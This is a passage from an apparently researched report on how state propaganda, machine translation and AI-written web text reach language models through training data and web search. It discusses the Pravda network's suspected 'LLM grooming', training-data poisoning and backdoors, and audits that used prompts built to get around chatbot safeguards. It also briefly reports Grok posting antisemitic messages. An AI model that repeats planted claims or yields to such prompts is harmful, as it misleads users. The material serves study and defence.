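The Chinese government means its scripts to influence people. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so hardly any of them could have been aimed at chatbots. They are therefore closer to Harsby's articles for tourists than to data poisoning.

Waight and colleagues call the mechanism "conceptually similar to training data poisoning", but add that it does not require intent. "Systematic bias" is probably a better name for the whole effect, with coordinated text as one of its causes. Much of the bias comes from selection and emphasis rather than false statements, and some comes from missing text. The researchers also studied public health advice, using vaccination schedules from dozens of countries, and concluded that other institutions can influence models in a similar way.

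Intent matters mainly for the future, because a government that wants to influence models can study what crawlers collect and what filters keep. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have done this, but expect them to try if they aren't already. Wang (2026) reports in *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* that Beijing has launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data. The plan could be ordinary industrial policy, but it would be poisoning if officials chose the data to spread their worldview through foreign models.

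This kind of bias is in some ways harder to remove than planted text. Deleting official websites from the training data leaves the passages that other pages copied from them, and deduplication does little about pages that share only a few sentences. A company could translate every question into English before answering it, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the difference between answers in different languages without removing the state's influence. More independent writing in Chinese would help balance the state's version, but censorship limits how much of it exists.

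## The Pravda network and attempts to influence chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publish an enormous number of articles and have almost no readers. It is the best-known case in which researchers suspect that the intended audience is software. Chinese officials, by contrast, wrote their scripts for people, and language models learned from them as a side effect. Most research on the Pravda network has tested what chatbots find when they search the web, and there is much less evidence about what models learned from it in training.

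### What the network publishes

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first described the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that Viginum had traced the network to TigerWeb, a small IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025.

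The sites copy all their material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Russian Telegram channels, and use software to translate it into dozens of languages. The translations are often poor. For example, several sites spell BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", a transliteration of the Russian spelling.

The commonly cited figure of 3.6 million articles a year comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Researchers at this US nonprofit picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random in early 2025 and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 articles, which the researchers scaled up to the whole network and a full year.

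The figure of 3.6 million articles a year is a rough estimate. One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same method would give about two million a year. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the researchers think the true total is higher. The figure is an annual rate based on a few days in early 2025, though NewsGuard and others have since described it as the number of articles published in 2024.

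The network's output may also have changed since then. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a study by the broadcaster NDR of the network's German-language site. The site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, an average of over 700 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

### What researchers infer about its aim

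The main evidence that the network publishes for machines is that its sites are hard for people to use and attract few readers. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function, that scrolling often failed and that pictures overlapped the text. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The researchers concluded that the most likely audience was automated. They named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", flooding the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat it. If that is the network's aim, the tactic is a form of data poisoning.

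They also gave two other explanations, which could be true at the same time. The network's operators may want to saturate the web so that people, news sites and Wikipedia editors come across its claims more often. The operators may also want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes claims more believable. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor with that motive might well publish millions of articles without caring who reads them.

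It is unclear from the timing whether the network was built to influence chatbots. The American Sunlight Project notes that the first Pravda-branded sites appeared in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT was released, but NewsGuard dates the start of the wider network to April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Viginum found that the operators had optimised the sites for search engines, which would help them reach people as well as chatbots.

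John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia and makes propaganda there, made the most direct statement of intent when he told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that Russian propagandists have discussed the idea, but he is better known for his own fake news sites than for any role in the Pravda network. It is plausible, perhaps even likely, that the network aims at chatbots, but this is still an inference, so NewsGuard's claim to have "confirmed" it is too strong.

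### Two audits, 33% and 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and published the results in March 2025. Its analysts gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

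Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the following month. They asked each chatbot 13 questions eight times, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to the Pravda network appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those answers used the links to support a falsehood.

Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. The claim is false because Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned the app and told the chatbot to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". A chatbot that accepts the premise of a question will fail NewsGuard's test more often than theirs.

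The headline figure then depends on the mix of questions. Suppose chatbots repeat a falsehood in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 30% of answers to leading ones and 60% of answers to malicious ones. The figure would be 33% in an audit with equal numbers of each, and 10% in an audit with only neutral questions. NewsGuard's report did not give separate figures for the three styles. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote it, told the German broadcaster DW that malicious prompts were more likely to produce false answers, but that neutral and leading ones produced some too.

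The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They tested different sets of chatbots too, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary users get false answers, because nearly every question was about a claim that the network had promoted. The 8% is also less reliable than a sample of 416 answers would suggest, because all 34 links to the network came from five of the 52 pairings of a question with a chatbot. Copilot linked to the network in all eight runs of three questions and in four runs of another, and Grok did so in six runs of one question. A slightly different list of questions could therefore have given a very different result.

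### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. When they asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim many news outlets have debunked, no chatbot linked to the Pravda network. When they asked the same question about Armenia, Copilot linked to the network every time. None of their three questions about well-known claims produced a link.

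A chatbot that searches for a claim about Armenian laboratories finds few pages besides those that promote the claim.

The team concludes that these gaps, rather than grooming, explain what chatbots do. The evidence for gaps is good, but it doesn't count much against grooming, because anyone who floods the web with propaganda will fill many gaps without choosing them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything. That is a reason to doubt that the network targets gaps carefully, but not to doubt that it fills them by flooding the web indiscriminately.

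Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, accepts that chatbots fail mainly where coverage is thin. When NewsGuard asked about the Russian massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except DeepSeek described it correctly. But several repeated a story about the death of a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Almost all the other web pages that mentioned that name were about a 19th-century immigrant to America. The two sides therefore largely agree about when chatbots go wrong but disagree about how much Russia is to blame.

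Counting links to the network is a poor way to measure its influence. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported a falsehood, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda article. At least 95 answers repeated a claim without such a link, though two of the ten chatbots cited no sources at all. Because the network only copies content, a chatbot could have found the same claim on the site of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, or on many other sites.

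### Later audits

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, measured how a question's wording affects how often chatbots link to sources attributed to the Russian state. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, which produced 300 answers. They counted links whether or not the chatbot agreed with the source. Such links appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

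Audits from 2026 show that results depend heavily on the subject tested. In January the Ukrainian analyst Ihor Samokhodskyi published a test in which he asked six models about seven famous Russian claims in English, Ukrainian and Russian. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that the Western models were generally accurate. According to Centrum.cz, they answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never openly endorsed the propaganda, though they sometimes presented facts as one side of a dispute. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, supported the Kremlin's version in 86% of its Russian-language answers.

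In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, asked chatbots only about claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. One was that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of their 128 answers, counting answers that named the source or warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. Mistral's answers to the same question about Volnoye ranged from a flat "yes" to a statement that there was no evidence.

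The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified a claim, and 52% refuted it, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Audit | What the questions were about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each asked in neutral, leading and malicious forms | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
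| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, asked as yes/no questions | Answers that confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, asked in neutral, biased and malicious forms | Links to Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
| Samokhodskyi | Seven famous claims | Western models' answers that openly endorsed the claim | 0% |
| Demos | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Answers that supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
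| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that presented the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

These figures can't show whether chatbots are improving, because every audit used different questions and most counted different things. The data-void explanation predicts low figures for famous claims and high ones for obscure claims.

### Retrieval and training

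When a chatbot cites the network, it has usually retrieved the article rather than learned it in training. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit quoted a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. That is too short a time for the article to have reached the model through pretraining, so the chatbot must have looked it up.

An even simpler example is the journalist's invented ranking of hot-dog eaters, which chatbots repeated within a day. According to the account Schneier quotes, it fooled ChatGPT and Google's chatbot and search summaries, but not Claude. Some answers said the page might be a joke. The journalist then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

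Retrieval makes an attack much easier, because a planted page only has to be among the few pages that a search returns, rather than outweigh a whole corpus. On an obscure subject, it may be the only relevant page. Its text can then change the chatbot's answer. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media had published the articles. The effect was strongest for English-language articles aimed at foreigners.

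Retrieval is also easier to fix in principle, because a company can block a site immediately without retraining the model. But blocking sites doesn't always stop a chatbot from repeating their claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. About as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, though 34 answers are too few to detect a small change. In May 2025, NewsGuard similarly found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same claims from other Russian sites.

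*SWARM* (2026) had people mark which of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that did, because mainstream sites also carried the narratives.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The best evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline*, which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found only 37 archived articles as of November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. One reason is that the site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for a crawler to find. The number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number the crawler collected.

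A site's design can affect whether archived copies include its text. Google uses the name Glassbridge for a network of websites run by Chinese public relations firms. These sites load their text with scripts, and DFRLab found no article text in the several archived copies it checked.

Forty thousand pages is very little for a training corpus. Li and colleagues found about 200 times as many English pages from Russian state outlets in FineWeb, 8.26 million in total. That total covers crawls since 2013 and counts some pages more than once, but those pages had passed FineWeb's filters, while the 40,000 had not been through them. A model trained on English web text probably learns far more about the Russian government's views from RT and similar outlets than from the Pravda network's copies.

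DFRLab cites the finding that 250 documents can poison a model as a reason for concern, but that finding was about backdoors, whereas a false claim about Ukraine usually has to compete with other reports. The archived pages also cover many subjects. Even if each of the 40,000 pages had promoted one of the 207 false claims that NewsGuard has traced to the network, there would be about 190 pages per claim on average. If one page in 26 survived cleaning, as in the Olmo 3 corpus, about seven would remain. That is probably too few for a model to learn a claim from them alone, although other Russian sites may repeat it.

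### What a memorised article shows

DFRLab also tested whether Russian propaganda had reached a model, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article that promoted the false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.

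This is strong evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in Llama's training data, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the story to a user who asked about laboratories in Ukraine. The model could complete the memorised article and still draw on the many reports that contradict it when answering a neutral question. DFRLab would have had to ask the model questions about the subject to find out whether the article influenced its answers.

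In a second test, DFRLab tried to get Llama to reproduce pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, but models are also trained on plenty of text that they cannot reproduce, so the pages may still have been in the training data.

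There is no result for the Pravda network itself because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab writes that the training data of language models "has already been compromised", but its evidence is the RT article and some press releases from Chinese state media and public relations firms. This evidence does not show that any model has learned a false claim from a Pravda site in training.

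A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with the network's pages and one without, and ask both the same questions with web search off. A similar experiment with Chinese state news showed a clear effect, but its training data contained a high concentration of that news. A simpler check would be to ask a recent chatbot about the network's more obscure claims with search on and then off. If the false answers disappeared when search was off, retrieval would be the likely cause.

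Some developers already exclude the network without waiting for such evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. But blocking addresses misses copies on other sites, as it does with Chinese state news. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite the network. If an editor has copied a false claim along with the link, the claim can enter a corpus through Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trusts.

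## Errors that spread through a whole language or the whole web

A false claim in English Wikipedia sits among millions of articles that many people read and correct. In some small languages, one person has written a large part of Wikipedia, which supplies much of the text a model can learn from. These Wikipedias are the nearest known cases to contamination of a whole corpus, though most of the people responsible meant well.

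### Encyclopedias by people who don't speak the language

In August 2020, readers learned that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia, which had about 55,000 articles in 2018. According to the technology news site Verdict, the teenager had made more than 100,000 edits since 2013, apparently in good faith, by replacing individual English words with Scots ones. The articles kept English grammar. Editors later deleted most of them, and the edition now has about 34,000 articles.

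A model could still learn true facts from those articles, but it would learn bad Scots. The teenager made the same kind of mistake thousands of times, so the errors resemble the coherent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments. There was probably too little other Scots text online to outweigh them.

Machine translation has since made such mistakes much quicker to produce. Judah reports in *Ranljivi jeziki so obsojeni na počasno smrt* (the Slovenian version of a 2025 article) that Kenneth Wehr, a German student of Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and deleted nearly all of its 1,500 or so articles. Wehr guesses that only one or two Greenlanders had ever written for it. Many articles were unchecked machine translations. Some contained strings of letters that were not words, and one gave Canada's population as 41.

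The English version, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, includes estimates for other Wikipedia editions. Volunteers in four African languages thought that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, contained machine-translated passages.

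A few people can dominate these editions because hardly anyone is there to stop them. Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, reports that the Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles in May 2026 but only 84 active editors and three administrators. English Wikipedia has rules for quickly deleting AI-generated articles and a team that looks for them, but 84 people could not keep up a similar effort. An edition with many articles may still have few writers. The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than six million articles, and a single program called Lsjbot created almost all of them. A mistake in that program's templates could appear in thousands of articles.

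Some languages also have little online text outside Wikipedia. Genbeta's *El 35% de las palabras son incomprensibles* cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia made up more than half of the AI training data for languages such as Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. A German team found in 2022 that it was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages. If Wikipedia supplies half of a language's training text, and half of that is uncorrected machine translation, then so is a quarter of all the training text in that language. An outside attacker could not easily corrupt that large a share of the training text in English.

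Judah describes a loop in which translation software learns from bad articles, translates worse, and helps people publish more of them. The bad articles are well documented, but their effect on later software is harder to establish because translation systems have improved for other reasons. A proper test would compare systems trained with and without the bad articles.

Human review can break the loop. The Open Knowledge Association, a charity, pays translators to correct AI drafts before publishing them. In Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), the charity's founder describes a study of 119 articles in which translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text. About three quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. These figures come from the charity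 itself, but they give some idea of the problems that remain when nobody checks the draft.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Widely used languages have more text and more editors, but machines now write many of their web pages too. Published estimates of the share range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different pages.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled web pages as the Internet Archive first saved them between August 2022 and May 2025. They kept English pages with a paragraph of at least 100 words and ran each page's longest paragraph through Pangram, a commercial AI-writing detector. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles and listicles. Graphite took 55,400 of them from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors.

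Other researchers have counted old pages as well as new ones. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls for the Pew Research Center and tested them for AI writing with an open version of the Pangram detector. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used the same detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, added a second detector for English, and corrected the results for both detectors' mistakes.

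| Source | Pages counted | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly archived, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% (mainly AI) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages crawled in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages crawled in August 2026 | 24% |
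| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages crawled in August 2026 | 33% |

The two 35% figures support each other less than they seem to. Both rely on detectors from the same company, and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. Graphite's figure is higher, probably because people most often ask chatbots to write articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) adds that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI, so any estimate also depends on how researchers classify mixed articles.

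The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, since both come from Common Crawl and largely from the same detector. Part of it is the correction for errors. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, it will flag

*f* = π*s* + (1 − π)*e*

of all pages, where π is the true share of AI-written pages. Solving for π gives

π = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

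Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of pages as containing AI text, along with about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If their detector caught 72% of AI text, the true share was about 13%, and if it caught only half, the share was about 18%. Short pages may account for much of the remaining gap between this study and *The uneven rise*, which found a share of 33%. *The uneven rise* counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of everything crawled. If the shorter pages contained no AI text, its figure would fall to about 19% of all English pages. By this rough arithmetic, the two studies seem to disagree less than their headline figures of 10% and 33% imply.

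The trends also differ. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had been level since early 2025, while *The uneven rise* found that the AI share of all pages was growing faster than before, at 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because a level AI share among new pages still raises the share among all pages as new pages accumulate and old ones disappear.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. In August 2026 it was on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked 90% of domains, but on 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. It was on about 30% of .com pages and 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The share in a finished training corpus could be lower than in these crawled pages, because filters remove most pages from obscure sites. It could also be higher, because the Olmo team trained its quality classifier partly on chatbot conversations, and the classifier may well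 give higher scores to pages that read like chatbot output.

### More alike, but not measurably more false

Dolezal and colleagues studied how AI text changes the web by comparing months when it was more common with months when it was less common. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning. On average, AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high.

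The study found no significant rise in false claims. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid annotators looked for evidence for or against them. The share of refuted claims had a slightly negative correlation with the amount of AI text, which could easily be due to chance. The study compared only 33 months, so it could easily have missed a small increase in errors, and other changes over those years could have affected the results. Three quarters of the American adults surveyed believed that AI text was making them encounter more false information, but the data don't support that belief.

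They also found no significant loss of variety in style, but they measured it by how many three-letter sequences pages shared, which is probably too crude. Bestvater and colleagues counted phrases instead and found that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled since 2023 and em dashes had about doubled.

### What happens when models learn from models

If future models train on machine-written text, they may lose some of the variety that earlier models kept, a problem called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made it widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, an article in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation for every passage in the training set. They trained the next model on the resulting dataset, which was the same size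 as the original, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, the damage was minor.

Part of the cause is simple sampling. Suppose one page in 10,000 mentions a particular hamlet, and a model has learned this perfectly. If the model writes 10,000 new pages, the chance that none of them mentions the hamlet is

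(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

A model trained only on those pages would learn nothing about the hamlet, and neither would its successors. Rare subjects drop out by chance while common ones remain, so the text becomes narrower with each generation. Imperfect training and the limits of the model's design add further errors. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse, and the later stage, when the output barely resembles the original data, late collapse.

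The temperature setting can speed this up. Of the pages about Velmouth, 55% give the date as 1683, 35% give 1610, and ten other dates have 1% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each date's probability and rescales the results, which gives 71% for 1683, 29% for 1610 and 0.2% for the other dates combined. If a second model learns from that output and writes at the same temperature, 1683 reaches 86%. Here the majority is right, so the text becomes more accurate as it becomes less varied. If most pages had given 1610, the same process would have removed the correct date. Low temperature helped the chess models for the same reason, but those models learned from human games, not from each other.

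Model collapse is mainly a loss of variety. It leads to false output when the true claim is less common in the data than the false one, when errors accumulate over several generations of models, or when a model replaces a lost fact with a fabricated one.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

In the *Nature* experiment, machine text replaced all or most of the human text at each step. The web is different because most old pages stay in archives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models have written. The experiments used small language models trained on children's stories, as well as models that generate molecules and images. Performance got worse with each generation under replacement, but not under accumulation.

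They also explained the difference with linear regression. Suppose that fitting one batch of data adds an average squared error *v*. Under replacement, each new model starts from its predecessor's mistakes and adds another *v*, so after *n* generations the error is *nv*. Under accumulation, the newest batch is only one of *n*, so its random error moves the model by 1/*n* as much and adds *v*/*n*² to the squared error. The total is

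*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times *v*, where π is now the usual constant. After ten generations, replacement gives an error of 10*v* and accumulation gives 1.55*v*.

But the training set keeps growing as data accumulates, and so does the compute needed to train on it. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample. Performance got worse slowly, without the sharp decline seen when new data replaced the old.

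*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), seems to contradict these results. It proves, again for regression, that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse if its share stays fixed as the dataset grows. This happens for the same reason that the error on clean text was *r*² in the one-parameter example of poisoning. If a share *p* of the data comes from a model that is wrong by *c*, the learner ends up with a squared error of *p*²*c*², however much data it has. With *p* = 1%, that is 0.0001*c*². If single measurements scatter by about *c*, random error falls to this level after 10,000 examples, and more data of the same mixture barely helps beyond that.

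In this theorem, collapse means that the error stops falling, a far milder failure than a model producing lists of jackrabbits. (In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature.) How high the error stays depends on *c*, the distance between the synthetic text and the truth, which filtering or checking the text can reduce.

Later experiments at larger scale were fairly reassuring. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased text led to no sign of collapse at the scales they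 studied, but training on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch led to some of the predicted decline. This fits the theory, because the content of a rephrased page still comes from a human writer, while the content of a generated textbook comes from the model.

These were single rounds of training, though, and web text passes through many. It also comes from many different models, whose errors may partly cancel out or may coincide because the models learned from much the same data. Small languages are in more danger than English. When a language has little human writing to begin with and machine translations make up most of its new text, adding machine text to the corpus is close to replacing the human text.

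### When the developer rewrites the corpus

On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced on his social network X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage. He also asked X users to reply with divisive facts, politically incorrect but true, for Grok's training.

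xAI's known actions are more limited. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. In the announcement, xAI credited a large increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, and a wider collection of training data with checkable answers. It did not describe a rewritten corpus. The day before the release, Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler", but xAI blamed a change in the instructions around the model, not the underlying model. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles written or adapted by Grok, some nearly identical to Wikipedia's. Grokipedia is a rewritten reference work for people to read, and it does not show that xAI rewrote its training data.

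Rewriting a corpus is feasible. Slocum and colleagues paid between $0.80 and $4 per million tokens for synthetic documents. At those prices, generating 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo 3 mix, would cost between about $5 million and $24 million. Developers already rewrite text on a comparable scale. For example, they generated eight trillion synthetic tokens for the Arcee models. Maini and colleagues (2024) helped establish the practice with *Rephrasing the Web*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, then trained on the paraphrases together with the original pages. This made pretraining about three times faster.

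A paraphrase is supposed to keep a page's claims, and in Maini and colleagues' method the original page stays in the data, where it can contradict a bad paraphrase. Under Musk's proposal, the model would instead delete errors, so it would have to decide which claims are wrong. It learned most of what it knows from the same corpus, so it can catch random mistakes that other text contradicts, but it is likely to keep the myths and biases it shares with its sources.

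Suppose such a model wrongly dates Velmouth to 1610. It would change 1683 to 1610 on page after page, and if the developer discarded the originals, all 3,000 pages would agree. They would look like separate sources even though the date on all of them reflected one model's judgment, and a model trained on them could not learn that anyone had disagreed. The same would happen if the developer told the model to prefer one view of a political question. Either could happen without bad faith, since the developer may believe it is removing errors.

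Keeping the original pages in the corpus would limit the damage, as would correcting only what a program or a measurement can check, such as sums and computer code. Outsiders can verify these precautions only if the developer publishes its data, as the Olmo team does. Otherwise they have to infer from the model's answers what changed, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state news.
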